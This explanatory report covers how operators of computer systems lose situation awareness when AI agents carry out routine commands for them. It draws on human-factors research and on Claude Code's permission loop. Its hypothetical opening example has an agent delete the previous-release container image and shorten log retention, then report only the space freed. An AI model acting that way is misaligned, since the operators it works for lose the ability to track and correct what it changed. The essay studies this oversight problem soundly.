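# Loss of situational awareness when AI agents carry out routine system actions

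## What operators need to know, and how agents act on their systems

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it read and change a computer system over many steps. People who run computer systems increasingly have agents run the small commands they once typed themselves, such as restarting a service, moving files or changing a setting. These routine actions are minor and frequent, and they seldom cause trouble. Delegating them saves time, but the person responsible for the system may no longer see each change as it happens.

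For example, an engineer might ask an agent to free some space on a web server whose 100 GB disk is 96 percent full. A few minutes later, the agent replies with one line, "35 GB freed, disk now at 61 percent." To free the space, the agent listed the largest directories, deleted old logs, cut how long the server keeps logs from thirty days to seven, and removed container images (packaged copies of the application) that no running process was using. One of those images held the previous release, which the team would restore if the current one failed. The agent did not touch a log file that has been growing by 2 GB an hour since the morning.

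Nothing has broken, and the engineer got what they asked for. But the engineer does not know that a quick rollback to the previous release is no longer possible, or that the 39 GB now free will last less than twenty hours at 2 GB an hour.

### State, mental model and situation awareness

The engineer is an operator, a term for anyone responsible for a running system, from a reactor operator to a developer on call. The engineer has lost track of the system state, which is how the system is configured and what it is doing now, including its files, services, settings, permissions and work in progress.

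State is different from the operator's mental model, which is a lasting understanding of how the system is built and how it behaves. The engineer's mental model includes the fact that the team undoes a bad release by restarting the previous container image, while the state includes whether that image is on the disk this afternoon. If an agent deletes the image during a delegated clean-up, the engineer's mental model is still correct, but their picture of the state is now wrong and they have no particular reason to suspect it. A new colleague may instead see every current reading on the screen but have little idea what any of them implies.

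Mental models can also deteriorate, though probably more slowly. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), which presents an interface for overseeing coding agents, uses "project comprehension" to mean a developer's understanding of what a system does, why it works that way and how its parts fit together. It starts from the premise that this understanding is harder to maintain once developers mostly specify what they want and evaluate the results.

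Situation awareness is the knowledge an operator has of the present moment. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, divides it into three levels:

- **Perception** is noticing the relevant facts. The disk is 96 percent full, and one log file is 2 GB bigger than it was an hour ago.
- **Comprehension** is understanding what the facts mean together. Somebody switched on detailed logging for this morning's release and forgot to switch it off, so the growth will not stop by itself.
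- **Projection** is anticipating what comes next. The last 4 GB will be gone in about two hours, and the database will then be unable to save new records.

Each level depends on the one below it. An operator who never noticed the log file cannot explain it, and so cannot foresee the database failure. In Endsley's scheme, operators rely heavily on a mental model to direct their attention to the readings that matter, comprehend them and project what will happen next. An experienced administrator can therefore look at two numbers and predict what will go wrong two hours later.

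The three levels came from aviation, but they fit computers fairly well. *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation* (2026) applies them to security teams. It uses alerts from detection software for perception, graphs of which event caused which for comprehension, and forecasts of how an attack may develop for projection. The evidence has transferred less easily than the terms, and the paper describes the idea as underexplored in cybersecurity compared with aviation and military operations.

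### How researchers measure it

Accident statistics were part of the concept's appeal. Endsley cites a review of major airline accidents from 1989 to 1992 that identified problems with situation awareness as a major causal factor in 88 percent of those associated with human error. Such figures depend on investigators' judgements after the crash, and the reasoning can be circular if investigators infer from the crew's error that the crew had lost awareness, then use that loss to explain the error. Avoiding this requires measuring what people know independently of how well they then perform.

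Researchers usually measure situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Participants do a task in a simulator. At a moment they cannot predict, the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the displays, asks them questions at all three levels and then resumes the simulation. The questions are chosen at random from a large set so that participants cannot prepare by watching only a few items. The experimenter marks the answers against the simulator's record, within some tolerance (a ground speed might count as right if it is within 10 miles an hour), and relies on an expert's judgement where the record is not enough. For the web server, suitable questions would be which images are on the disk, why usage has risen since morning and when the disk will next be full.

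Asking people to rate their own awareness is much easier but much less informative. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews that together cover at least 477 studies, reports that the most popular self-rating scale usually shows no significant correlation with scores from direct questioning. Self-ratings seem to follow confidence and workload, and people whose task went well may rate their awareness highly even when it was poor. People also cannot lower their rating to account for a fact they do not know they are missing. The engineer with the freshly cleaned disk would probably report excellent awareness, but that rating would not be good evidence of it.

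SAGAT has a better record. *Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends it as current best practice, citing an analysis in which SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, and in 94 percent of the 64 that used it as designed. The researcher who devised SAGAT also carried out that analysis, so its results warrant some caution. Evidence on SAGAT's reliability is also inconsistent.

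A more awkward objection for computer work is that blanking the screen makes the test partly one of memory. System administrators do not memorise disk usage; they run a command to check it. A low score could therefore mean that someone sensibly relied on the display. This objection is reasonable for facts that an operator would think to check, but much weaker for the missing container image, which the engineer has no reason to look up until the team needs it.

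Researchers can't freeze a live production system to question its operator, so most results of this kind come from simulators. Performance also depends on more than awareness. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 87 studies and found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. This is strong enough to make a loss of awareness a concern, but not to treat that loss as a failure in itself.

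### One cycle of an agent's work

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is one example of the agents that now act on such systems. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) describes it as a language model working in a loop, with access to files and to the shell, the program people use to type commands to a computer.

On the web server, the loop might begin with the agent running a read-only command that lists the size of each directory. The model uses the output to write another command, such as one that deletes logs more than seven days old. Before that command runs, the software around the model checks it against rules that the operator or the employer has set. A rule may forbid the command, and in Claude Code no other rule can override that ban. A rule may also allow the command without asking the operator. Otherwise, the agent sends the operator a permission prompt,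 which is a request to run that particular command, and waits for an answer. Once the command has permission, the agent runs it and the output returns to the model as text, which the model uses to choose the next command. The loop continues until the model treats the task as finished and writes its report.

Operators can change how often an agent stops for their approval. In one of Claude Code's permission modes, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) decides whether to approve actions in place of a person. Another mode skips permission prompts altogether, and Soldani would limit it to isolated containers and virtual machines.

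The operator's work is less continuous. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a framework for supervising coding agents, sorts what developers do into planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching (giving the agent new direction partway through) and fixing things by hand. While waiting, the developer leaves the agent running and steps away, or turns to another task or a second agent. A developer who waits and then reviews has missed the intermediate output, where the directory sizes and the names of the deleted images appeared.

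How much of that the operator learns depends on what the agent reports. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists what an agent has to convey to its user: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, whether it caused side effects or changes to the environment, and whether it reached the goal. The one-line message about the disk covers only the last item. The side effects are what matter for system state, and Bansal and colleagues warn that an agent able to run code can corrupt files or alter important settings.

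Soldani has similar worries and recommends trusting "observed evidence, not an agent's closing statement". This is good advice for checking whether the work is correct, but it helps less with awareness. The disk report was true, and the engineer could confirm the 61 percent with a single command and still know nothing about the image.

It is hard to say how much of the world's system administration is done by AI agents in 2026. A count of users would lump together people who ask for a few lines of code and people who let an agent restart a server. The products' capabilities are clearer. According to Soldani, by November 2026 Claude Code could run unattended in cloud infrastructure, schedule its own later work, and delegate to as many as a thousand copies of itself in a single run. Soldani's handbook assumes that whole organisations deploy it, with central policies and a default permission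 mode for each group of staff. Soldani judges that its scope now "exceeds what a single practitioner can supervise by attention alone".

### Who does which part of the task

When we say that an agent "does" the clean-up, we leave out how the work is divided between the agent and the operator. Kaber and Endsley's 1997 paper on process control, *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, breaks a control task into four functions: monitoring (scanning displays to see the state of the system), generating (formulating options for reaching the goal), selecting (deciding on one option) and implementing (carrying it out). The human or the computer can perform each function, or they can share it.

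With those four functions it is possible to separate the arrangements that people actually use with agents.

| Arrangement | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human does everything | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| The agent proposes and the human runs | Human and agent | Agent | Human | Human |
| The agent proposes and runs after approval | Human and agent | Agent | Human | Agent |
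| The agent runs unasked | Mostly agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

The two middle rows differ in a single cell. An executor runs the command, whoever proposed it, while an approver accepts or rejects a command that the agent will then run. Both can refuse to let the previous release be deleted, so the two roles offer similar protection against a bad command. But an executor and an approver may not know the same amount about the server, because someone can have the power to block a command without knowing the system's state.

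The table simplifies what happens in practice. An operator may run the risky commands and let the agent run the rest. "Selecting" also overstates the approver's role, since a permission prompt normally presents one command to approve or reject.

Kaber and Endsley arrange the possible divisions of work between human and computer into a scale of ten levels, from manual control to full automation. An agent that runs commands after approval matches the level they call Rigid System, in which the computer generates options, the human selects one and the computer implements it. An agent that runs commands unasked matches Supervisory Control if the operator keeps watching, and Full Automation if nobody does. The executor, a human who runs an agent's commands, has no exact counterpart, because at every level where the computer helps to generate options, it also at least partly implements them. The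 nearest level is Shared Control, where human and computer share both generation and implementation. Applying laboratory results from this scale to an executor therefore requires a little extrapolation.

Kaber and Endsley describe accepting or rejecting another controller's actions as passive information processing. They group it with monitoring and supervising as work that takes a person out of direct control, because it consists largely of scanning information and agreeing or disagreeing, without the planning, deciding and acting that direct control involves. They made this classification long before anyone approved an AI agent's shell commands, and their own experiment with thirty students gave a more mixed picture of awareness than the classification suggests.

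They worry about the moment when the automation can no longer handle a problem. In one of their examples, a Boeing 747's engine was gradually failing. The autopilot kept correcting for the lost thrust, so the pilot did not notice the failure until the autopilot could correct no further. The aircraft then fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. An agent that clears the web server's disk every evening could hide the runaway log in much the same way.

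In computer work, the corresponding moment is a takeover, when the operator must diagnose or repair the system without relying on the agent. The engineer might face one that same night if the new release fails while the agent is unavailable and the previous image is missing from the disk.

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people perform worse when they must take over from automation after a period of not acting themselves. They tend to be slower to notice that something is wrong and to work out the system's state, and they may have lost some of the skill they need to fix it. Operators who delegate routine actions to an agent need to know how far this problem applies to their own work, and when running the agent's commands themselves protects them better than approving the commands.

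## How running commands keeps knowledge current, and what delegation removes

An operator has to know something about the system to type a command, and they usually learn a little more from the result. But people also type many commands without thinking, so it is easy to exaggerate the effect on their knowledge.

The job concerns a database server with two volumes, which are separate areas of storage that can fill up independently. The main disk holds 200 GB and is 94 percent full. The second volume holds 500 GB, mostly old customer files that hardly change, and is 74 percent full. Every night a scheduled job writes a 5 GB backup of the database to a directory on the main disk, and the backups pile up there until somebody clears them out at the end of the quarter. Six commands fix the shortage of space:

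1. List how full each volume is.
2. Measure the largest directories on the main disk.
3. Delete compressed logs more than a month old, which frees 8 GB.
4. Empty the cache of downloaded software packages, which frees 4 GB.
5. Move the 60 GB of backups to the second volume and leave a link in their old place.
6. List how full each volume is again.

The link is a tiny file that redirects programs from the old directory to the new one. The backup job keeps writing to the same path without being reconfigured, but its files now go to the second volume. Usage of the main disk drops to 58 percent.

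### One command run by hand

Suppose the engineer is working without an agent and has reached the fifth command. Before typing it, they expect the move to fit and leave 70 GB free, because the backups take up 60 GB and the second volume has 130 GB free. Most people would do this calculation at least roughly, because a move that runs out of space halfway is a nuisance to clean up.

Next they choose the target and the options. They have to name a directory on the second volume and decide whether to leave a link or edit the backup job to write to the new location. To make that decision, they have to remember that a job writes to the old location every night.

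The engineer then runs the command, which takes several minutes because moving files between volumes means copying them and deleting the originals. It prints nothing when it succeeds, so the engineer has to check the result with the sixth command. The output shows the main disk at 58 percent and the second volume at 86 percent.

They compare the output with the sum they expected, and 86 percent matches. If the output had been 95 percent, they would have discovered that something else was filling the volume. A person with no expectation would not have been surprised, because 95 percent is not alarming in itself.

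Finally, they update their picture of the server. The backups are now stored on the second volume, which has 70 GB left, enough for fourteen nights at 5 GB a night. An engineer in a hurry may skip this step and close the terminal after seeing the 58 percent. But by then they have already used most of the figures they need for the projection and only have one division left to do.

### Working storage

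*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of how automation affects operators' knowledge, is about industrial plants. It argues that designers who distrust human operators automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, including taking over when the automation fails. The irony is that people can do this well only if they have been controlling the process, which is the work the designers took away.

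The operator loses, among other things, "working storage", Bainbridge's term for the knowledge of the current state that an operator uses to make decisions. It consists of the results of earlier predictions and decisions that will be useful later, rather than raw readings. On the database server, the raw reading is "86 percent", while working storage might contain "don't put anything else big on that volume, and sort out the backups before the end of next week".

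Working storage takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over immediately can act on only minimal information, and can't draw on wider knowledge of the plant until they've had time to check and think.

This partly answers the objection that administrators need not remember anything they can look up. The engineer can look up both percentages in a second, but the command that displays them doesn't show that backups started going to the second volume on Tuesday, or why somebody put them there.

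Bainbridge adds that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they look at while controlling the process, but may be as poor as anyone at noticing changes in the others. Running commands therefore keeps a person up to date on the parts of the system that the commands touch. The engineer who cleared the disk by hand learned about storage but not about a slow memory leak in the database.

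### What administrators said and did before AI agents

For *A Survey of System Administrator Mental Models and Situation Awareness* (2001), Hrebec and Stiber posted a questionnaire to twelve internet newsgroups about how system administrators come to know their systems, and received 54 replies. On average, respondents rated their mental picture of their own system as 77 percent complete. They attributed 49 percent of what they knew to hands-on experience, 25 percent to their own reading and research, about 13 percent to formal education and training, and 12 percent to working with others. When they did not know how to do or fix something, they experimented on the system 37 percent of the time.

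Administrators who credited more of their knowledge to hands-on work also rated their mental models as more complete, though the correlation was modest (0.35). Hrebec and Stiber acknowledge that this might be self-congratulation. The respondents were volunteers rating themselves, and most of the questions were about lasting understanding. The survey is therefore fair evidence of where administrators believe their mental models come from, but weak evidence of how they track a system's current state.

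For *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems* (2004), Barrett, Maglio and colleagues observed database and web administrators at work in large American data centres, usually one person a day, and collected nearly 200 hours of video. They wanted to advise the designers of "autonomic computing", an IBM-backed effort to build systems that would configure and repair themselves.

Barrett and colleagues rarely saw an administrator sit at a console and look through its screens to check on things. Administrators mostly reacted to failures. If that is typical, much of what they know about the current state must come from commands they run for some other purpose. Delegating those commands would then remove a source of knowledge that deliberate monitoring doesn't replace. The researchers don't draw this conclusion, but it fits their observation that administrators liked command lines partly because the terminal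 keeps earlier commands and their output on the screen, which reminds them where they are in a task.

The administrators also put a lot of effort into forming expectations. They could spend as much as a week preparing a handful of commands for a live system, rehearsing on test servers and writing notes such as "Check that the tables were created properly." This process can go wrong even when a person types everything. In one rehearsal, a database administrator called Christine, with a colleague checking each step, ran a script that had lost a semicolon during editing. They stopped it partway and wrongly concluded that it had already created a faulty table. When they tried to delete this table, the database returned errors because the table didn't exist. They assumed they had mistyped the delete command and tried one variation after another. Barrett and colleagues report that restoring the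 system to its starting point took over an hour.

Christine saw the raw output the whole time. She interpreted it through her mistaken picture of the system, and running commands by hand does not prevent that. But running them did keep producing errors that did not fit that picture, and those errors eventually led her and her colleague to the truth.

### Why people remember what they did

Experiments on memory help to explain why doing something leaves more behind than reading about it, although none of the ones below involved servers.

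The generation effect is that people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. In a typical experiment, one group completes a word with missing letters, such as ALC-H-L, and another reads the whole word. According to *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*, a meta-analysis of 86 studies by Bertsch and colleagues found an average effect size of 0.40, which is robust but modest. *Generation and the subjective feeling of “aha!” are independently related to learning* reports from the same meta-analysis that the advantage grows with the delay before the test, which is encouraging for an engineer who will need the memory in two weeks.

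The effect appears with words and numbers but not with nonwords, according to *From Thought to Senses*, so the material apparently has to mean something to the person. An engineer who copies out options they do not understand is probably closer to the nonword condition. The effect also depends on the type of test, though *Does text generation improve learning from expository text* describes meta-analyses that disagree about how. Two of them found the smallest effects in free recall, where people must remember without a hint, while a third, restricted to learning from text, found the largest effects there.

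*Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which the memory advantage of generating items over reading them was about twice as large when the same people did both as when separate groups did each. One explanation is that people who do both give more attention to the items they must generate and less to the ones they only read. An engineer who types the risky commands and lets an agent run the rest might then remember their own commands well partly because they give less attention to the agent's.

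The enactment effect is the equivalent for physical actions. *Using actions to enhance memory* describes an early experiment by Cohen in which participants performed a small action such as breaking a toothpick, watched the experimenter perform it, or only heard or read the instruction. They remembered the actions they had performed or watched better than those they had only heard or read about. *The Enactment Effect* (Roberts, MacLeod and Fernandes, 2022) reviewed 145 behavioural studies and found a large average advantage for performing the action (g = 1.23, or a little more than one standard deviation), though it varied with the design of the study and with what the other participants did instead of acting. *The Role of Item-Specific Information for the Retrieval Awareness of Performed Actions* reports that performing actions often improves memory by 20 to 30 percent over reading or listening.

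The evidence comparing doing with watching is much less clear-cut. Steffens, von Stülpnagel and Schult (2015), in *Memory Recall After "Learning by Doing" and "Learning by Viewing"*, found that people regularly recognise their own actions better than ones they watched. In free recall, the advantage typically appeared when performed and watched actions were mixed. *Enactment versus Observation* (2014) reports no advantage in free recall, even though the researchers chose the conditions they thought most likely to produce one.

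For operators, this means the memory research more clearly supports watching an agent's commands over reading a summary than running the commands over watching them. Having run the commands may still help more than having watched them when something breaks, because an error message is a cue. The engineer only has to recognise the path in the error as the directory they moved, rather than recall the link unprompted.

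Roberts and colleagues attribute the benefit of enactment primarily to planning the action and only secondarily to physically performing it. The physical act presumably contributes even less at a keyboard, where deleting a file feels the same as moving one. If so, a person who pastes in an agent's command misses most of the benefit, because the agent did the planning.

In a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) uses the generation effect to explain why people understand less of what is going on when automation acts for them. The talk's summary, "if you don't act, you can't remember", is too strong given the free-recall results, since people do remember things they only watched if they were paying attention.

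### Taking the steps away

Delegation removes the steps of a hand-run command in a fairly regular order.

Delegation usually removes the choice of command first. If the agent writes the fifth command and the engineer runs it, the engineer no longer has to work out where the backups should go or how the nightly job will find them. They can still form an expectation, but they don't have to. Bainbridge similarly argues that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly and act in a less integrated way than if they had worked out the sequence themselves, and that they get no practice in being "intelligent". In Bainbridge's view, a more reliable machine could replace someone who merely relays instructions.

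Delegation next removes the act of running the command. The engineer reads the fifth command in a permission prompt and approves it, and the agent runs it. The output now returns to the model. It may also scroll past on the engineer's screen, but they don't need it to continue, because the agent writes the sixth command.

The last thing delegation removes is the command output. The engineer hands over the whole job, does something else for ten minutes and comes back to a report: "Freed 72 GB by clearing old logs and cached packages and relocating backups. Main disk now at 58 percent." They have no expectation to compare this with, beyond a general hope that disk usage would be below 94 percent.

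*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) describes a flight-simulator experiment in which Berberian and colleagues removed steps in much the same sequence. At first, participants avoided a collision by choosing a new heading, dialling it in and pressing a button to engage it. The computer then took over the choice, then the dialling as well, and finally everything. The more of the procedure it took over, the less participants felt they had performed the manoeuvre.

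That experiment measured the feeling of control, which is a poor guide to knowledge. In their own experiments, Ueda and colleagues had people follow a moving target with a joystick while a computer secretly corrected some of the error. The help made people feel more in control, and that feeling began to decline only when the computer corrected more than 90 percent of the error. An engineer who approves a few commands a day could plausibly also feel in charge of a server while knowing little about it.

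Barrett and colleagues, drawing on Endsley, give three reasons why automation tends to lower situation awareness: it makes operators less vigilant, turns them from active participants into passive observers, and reduces the feedback they receive. They were writing about self-managing systems, two decades before people delegated clean-ups to language models, so applying their reasons to an agent's reports requires some inference.

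Bainbridge cites studies from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. People also become complacent when the automation is usually right. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews evidence that operators look at the raw sources of information less often when automation is running than when they are in control. It also describes an experiment in which people detected more than 70 percent of engine failures when they monitored the engines themselves. Detection fell substantially when automation did the monitoring and participants had two other tasks, but not when supervising the automation was their only task.

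The condition with other tasks is the realistic one, because people delegate a clean-up so they can do something else. After thirty correct reports in a row, the engineer will probably stop opening the full record of what the agent did. Relying on a warning instead is also risky. Kaber and Endsley describe a 1987 crash in Detroit in which an airliner's crew relied on an alarm that should have sounded because the wings were not set for take-off. The alarm did not work, nobody checked by hand, and only one person on board survived.

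**Passive processing.** The engineer can read "relocating backups" in the report, agree that it sounds sensible, and move on without having to subtract 60 from 130. This may be the most important of the three reasons, since one of Endsley's experiments, on a navigation task, pointed to the shift from active to passive processing as the most likely cause of lower awareness.

Better reports may not solve the problem either. Bainbridge cites research suggesting that people remember data better the more they process its meaning, and wonders how much an operator will learn from information presented so well that they don't have to think about it. A clear summary that is quick to read may also be easy to forget. Bainbridge offered this as speculation, and it is a weaker argument than the one about missing information.

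**Feedback.** Barrett and colleagues observe that designers of automated systems typically hide details once they conclude that operators no longer need them. An agent makes a similar selection each time it writes a summary, guided by its task. The task was to free space on the main disk, so the report includes the figure for that disk. The output of the sixth command also contained the figure for the second volume, which nobody had asked about. Administrators pick up most of what they learn from raw output incidentally, when they run a command to find out one thing and notice something else two lines down.

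Agents have an advantage over older automation because they typically work through ordinary commands and text. The software can therefore keep the raw output for anyone who wants it, whereas pilots never had access to an autopilot's inner workings in that form. Information the engineer missed is probably still in the log, which helps a great deal once the engineer suspects a problem but hardly at all before then.

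### Two weeks later

On the fifteenth night the second volume is full and the backup fails. The error reads "no space left" and names the old directory. Most people would assume that directory is on the main disk, which has more than 80 GB free.

How well the engineer can interpret this depends on how they took part in the clean-up. The entries below are inferred from the steps already described, not measured.

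| Fact about the server | Engineer ran the commands | Engineer approved them | Engineer read only the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main disk fell to 58 percent | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| The backups are on the second volume | Knows | Knows, if they read the command | Knows they moved, but not where |
| A link redirects the old path | Knows | Knows, if they read to the end of the command | Does not know |
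| The second volume rose to 86 percent | Saw it | Saw it only if they read the output | Does not know |
| The second volume would fill in two weeks | Could work it out | Could work it out only with the figure above | Could not work it out |

The engineer who ran the commands has a good chance of recognising the path and checking the right volume straight away. They might even have prevented the failure, though many people would have intended to and forgotten. The approver's outcome varies most because it depends on how closely they read one line of a prompt. The engineer who read only the report starts with a contradiction, and may spend a while investigating permissions or the database before listing the directory and finding the link.

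For a competent administrator the difference may be half an hour. That is tolerable if the only problem is a failed backup, but much worse if the backup failed several nights ago, nobody noticed, and the database has just been lost. Barrett and colleagues retell a roughly similar real case from before AI agents. An operator reformatted a disk of database backups, assuming a second backup existed, but the second one had failed long before and nobody had repaired it. The main database crashed during the reformatting, and the organisation lost a significant amount of data. The operator may have understood backups well, but was wrong about the current state of these ones.

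### How small gaps add up

Missing one change matters more than it seems to, even for an engineer who keeps up with nearly all the others, as simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose an agent makes *n* changes to a system, and the engineer registers each one independently with probability *p*. On average, the engineer misses *n*(1 − *p*) changes. The probability that they miss none, and so have a complete picture, is *p*^*n*.

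The clean-up deleted logs, emptied a cache and moved the backups. Ten jobs with three changes each make thirty changes. If the engineer has an independent 95 percent chance of noticing each one, they miss 1.5 changes on average, and the chance that they notice all thirty is 0.95^30, or about 21 percent. To have an even chance of noticing all thirty, they would need an almost 98 percent chance of noticing each one.

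These figures are illustrative. The 95 percent is an assumption, and a generous one for somebody who reads only reports.

The assumption of independence is also wrong, because misses tend to cluster. An engineer who skips a report misses everything in it. If the three changes in each job are always noticed or missed together, the engineer still misses 1.5 changes on average, but the chance of missing nothing rises to 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. When the engineer does miss something, though, it is every change in a job.

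Missing one change can also make an engineer misunderstand later ones. If the agent next reports that it deleted 20 GB from the old backup directory, an engineer who doesn't know about the link will think the space was freed on the wrong disk. Engineers' actual awareness is therefore worse than the formula implies.

Corrections have the opposite effect. The next time the engineer lists that directory, they will see the link and correct their picture of the system, but the formula does not account for this. It also counts every change equally, although nobody needs to know that the package cache is empty. Even so, a high rate of noticing each change does not add up to a complete picture over many changes.

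### Three losses on different timescales

The loss discussed so far is of knowledge about the system's current state, which goes out of date in minutes to days. Operators who don't act can also lose their mental model of the system and their manual skill. Bainbridge treats these two losses separately because they deteriorate differently and need different remedies. The paper gives no durations for them, so "months" for the mental model and "years" for manual skill are rough guesses.

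| What the operator loses | Rough timescale | Example on the database server | How to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | Minutes to days | Where the backups are now | Inspect the system |
| Mental model | Months | How the backup job finds its directory | Use the knowledge and see the results |
| Manual skill | Years | Moving 60 GB safely under pressure | Practise |

A mental model fades because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject that someone once passed an exam in and has not thought about since. This kind of knowledge also develops only through use and feedback about whether it worked, so teaching it in a classroom without practical exercises achieves little. An engineer who delegates every storage task could eventually forget that the backup job depends on a fixed path, and a colleague who joined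 after the agent took over might never have learned it. Bainbridge reports the same concern about the plants of the time, where former manual operators did the monitoring with skills that a later generation could not be expected to have.

Manual skill in a chemical plant depends partly on fine timing. An experienced operator changes the level of a process with as few adjustments as possible, and the output moves smoothly and quickly to its new value, while an inexperienced operator overshoots and corrects, making the output oscillate around the target. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has spent long enough monitoring may have lost this skill, yet will have to take over when something is already wrong and the job requires more skill than usual.

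The counterpart in system administration is fluency, which means knowing which command to run first, which options make it safe, and what to check before deleting anything. Fluency is probably less fragile than a plant operator's touch, because shell commands don't depend on split-second timing and anyone can look up their options. It still matters during an outage, when each lookup takes time.

Because these losses are separate, a remedy for one may do little for another. Practicing on a test server for an hour each week would help preserve an engineer's skill and, to some extent, their mental model, but it wouldn't teach them where the live backups are.

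Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or providing a simulator where that isn't possible. The paper's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Similarly, an engineer who had to fix one in ten of an agent's clean-ups would get regular practice that a more reliable agent would not provide.

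### The case for not knowing

One can reasonably argue that delegation is worth these losses, or even that it is an improvement. Nobody knows the full state of a large computer system. One administrator in Barrett and colleagues' study said that if operating a system required understanding the whole of it, "we are lost", and the researchers regard incomplete mental models as normal in the job. Administrators were also automating their own work long before AI agents arrived. They wrote scripts that checked large numbers of databases, published status pages and sent alerts. Each script replaced commands that somebody might otherwise have typed, and few people would ask administrators to go back to typing them.

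Working with details can also make it harder to see the whole system. In another of Barrett and colleagues' cases, a misconfigured firewall blocked traffic between two servers. The administrators moved rapidly among several tools, each covering one component, and consulted many experts. They had plenty of hands-on contact with the system but lacked an overview, and the researchers thought that a simple drawing of the whole configuration would have avoided hours of troubleshooting. Delegating small commands to an agent might give engineers time to make such a drawing.

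Some evidence from aviation supports this. Bainbridge cites a study in which pilots reported planning in more depth during an emergency with their own aircraft when the autopilot was flying, presumably because they were free to think about other things. But they reported planning in less depth under autopilot when the abnormal conditions were outside the aircraft, perhaps because the autopilot was dealing with those conditions for them. Another study found that manual control gave better results for a single simple task, while an autopilot gave better results in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. Delegation seems most useful to people who are overloaded, as many on-call engineers are.

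People may not use their freed attention to think about the larger picture. Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment in which pilots flew a simulated landing approach and occasionally answered questions about what they were thinking. At higher levels of automation, when they had no interaction with the system, they were more inclined to think about unrelated matters than to plan the rest of the flight. Engineers have even more competing for their attention, since another ticket is usually waiting.

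How much awareness people lose by delegating is also uncertain. Wickens describes the measured decline in situation awareness at higher degrees of automation as weak but statistically significant. Wickens also warns that the association between this decline and poorer performance after a failure does not prove that one causes the other.

Hrebec and Stiber offer a useful way to decide who needs situation awareness. Early lifts had a trained operator who opened the doors, chose the route and lined the lift up with the floor. As the machinery improved, the operator stayed for a time to override its mistakes, and was then removed. Today's passenger presses a button without knowing how the lift works, and nobody thinks they need situation awareness because they aren't expected to take over. Hrebec and Stiber compare an administrator whose system still depends on human intervention to someone in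 a skidding car. The driver is likely to respond better than a passenger who is handed the wheel mid-skid, even if the passenger was paying attention. This is an analogy that they did not test.

By that standard, most details of the clean-up are not worth knowing. The engineer will never need the names of the deleted logs, but someone will need to know where the backups are if the database is lost and has to be restored. Someone will also have to act when the 70 GB left on the second volume runs out. Yet these facts looked no more important than the others on the afternoon of the clean-up, when "relocating backups" was one item in a list with cached packages.

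An automatic alert could also have saved the backups. Set at 90 percent on the second volume, it would have gone off after four nights, with ten nights to spare, no matter who ran the commands. The engineer would then have had to work out why usage was growing on a volume that held old customer files.

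## Laboratory experiments on deciding without acting

The comparison of the three engineers two weeks after the clean-up was an inference, but psychologists have tested similar divisions of work in simulators since the 1990s. A person shares a task with a computer, the computer stops helping, and the experimenters measure how well the person copes. Some participants approved the computer's actions and others carried out the actions themselves, though none of them typed shell commands.

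### An expert system that failed

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. The expert system then failed, and the participants had to decide alone. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report that decisions took longer after the failure, and that the loss was greatest in the group that had used a "consensual" version of the expert system. They compare this version to an aid that carries out its own plan once a person confirms it. An agent with permission prompts works in much the same way, so the participants whose role was most like approving an agent's actions had the most trouble taking over.

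Slow decisions went together with low situation awareness. Across the levels of control, the rank correlation between the amount of automation and awareness was −0.84, where −1 would mean awareness fell with every increase in automation. The correlation with performance after the failure was the same.

This experiment suggested that passive processing was the most likely cause of lower awareness. The people who acted knew more and recovered faster, which seems to favor having people act, but a later experiment supported only part of that conclusion.

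### Ten ways to share a task

Kaber and Endsley tested all ten levels of their scale on a single task. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved across a display at different speeds towards a deadline at its centre. Participants scored points for eliminating boxes and lost points for each one that reached the deadline. They couldn't eliminate every box and got no credit for a half-eliminated one, so they needed a strategy.

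Thirty university students each completed four ten-minute trials. In two trials, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for one minute each time. In each of the other two, the experimenters tested the student's awareness three times with SAGAT. There were therefore sixty failure trials for ten levels, or about six per level if the experimenters divided them evenly. With so few trials, a difference between two neighbouring levels is less reliable than a pattern across several.

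While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped only with implementation. At the level called Action Support, the student makes the decisions and shares the work of carrying them out with the computer. At Batch Processing, the student queues the boxes and the computer works through them. Students did considerably better at both levels than under manual control. They dealt with fewer boxes when the computer also helped them devise a strategy. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), the full paper on the experiment, reports that devising options jointly gave worse results than leaving this to either the human or the computer alone. These results favour letting an agent carry out decisions that people have made.

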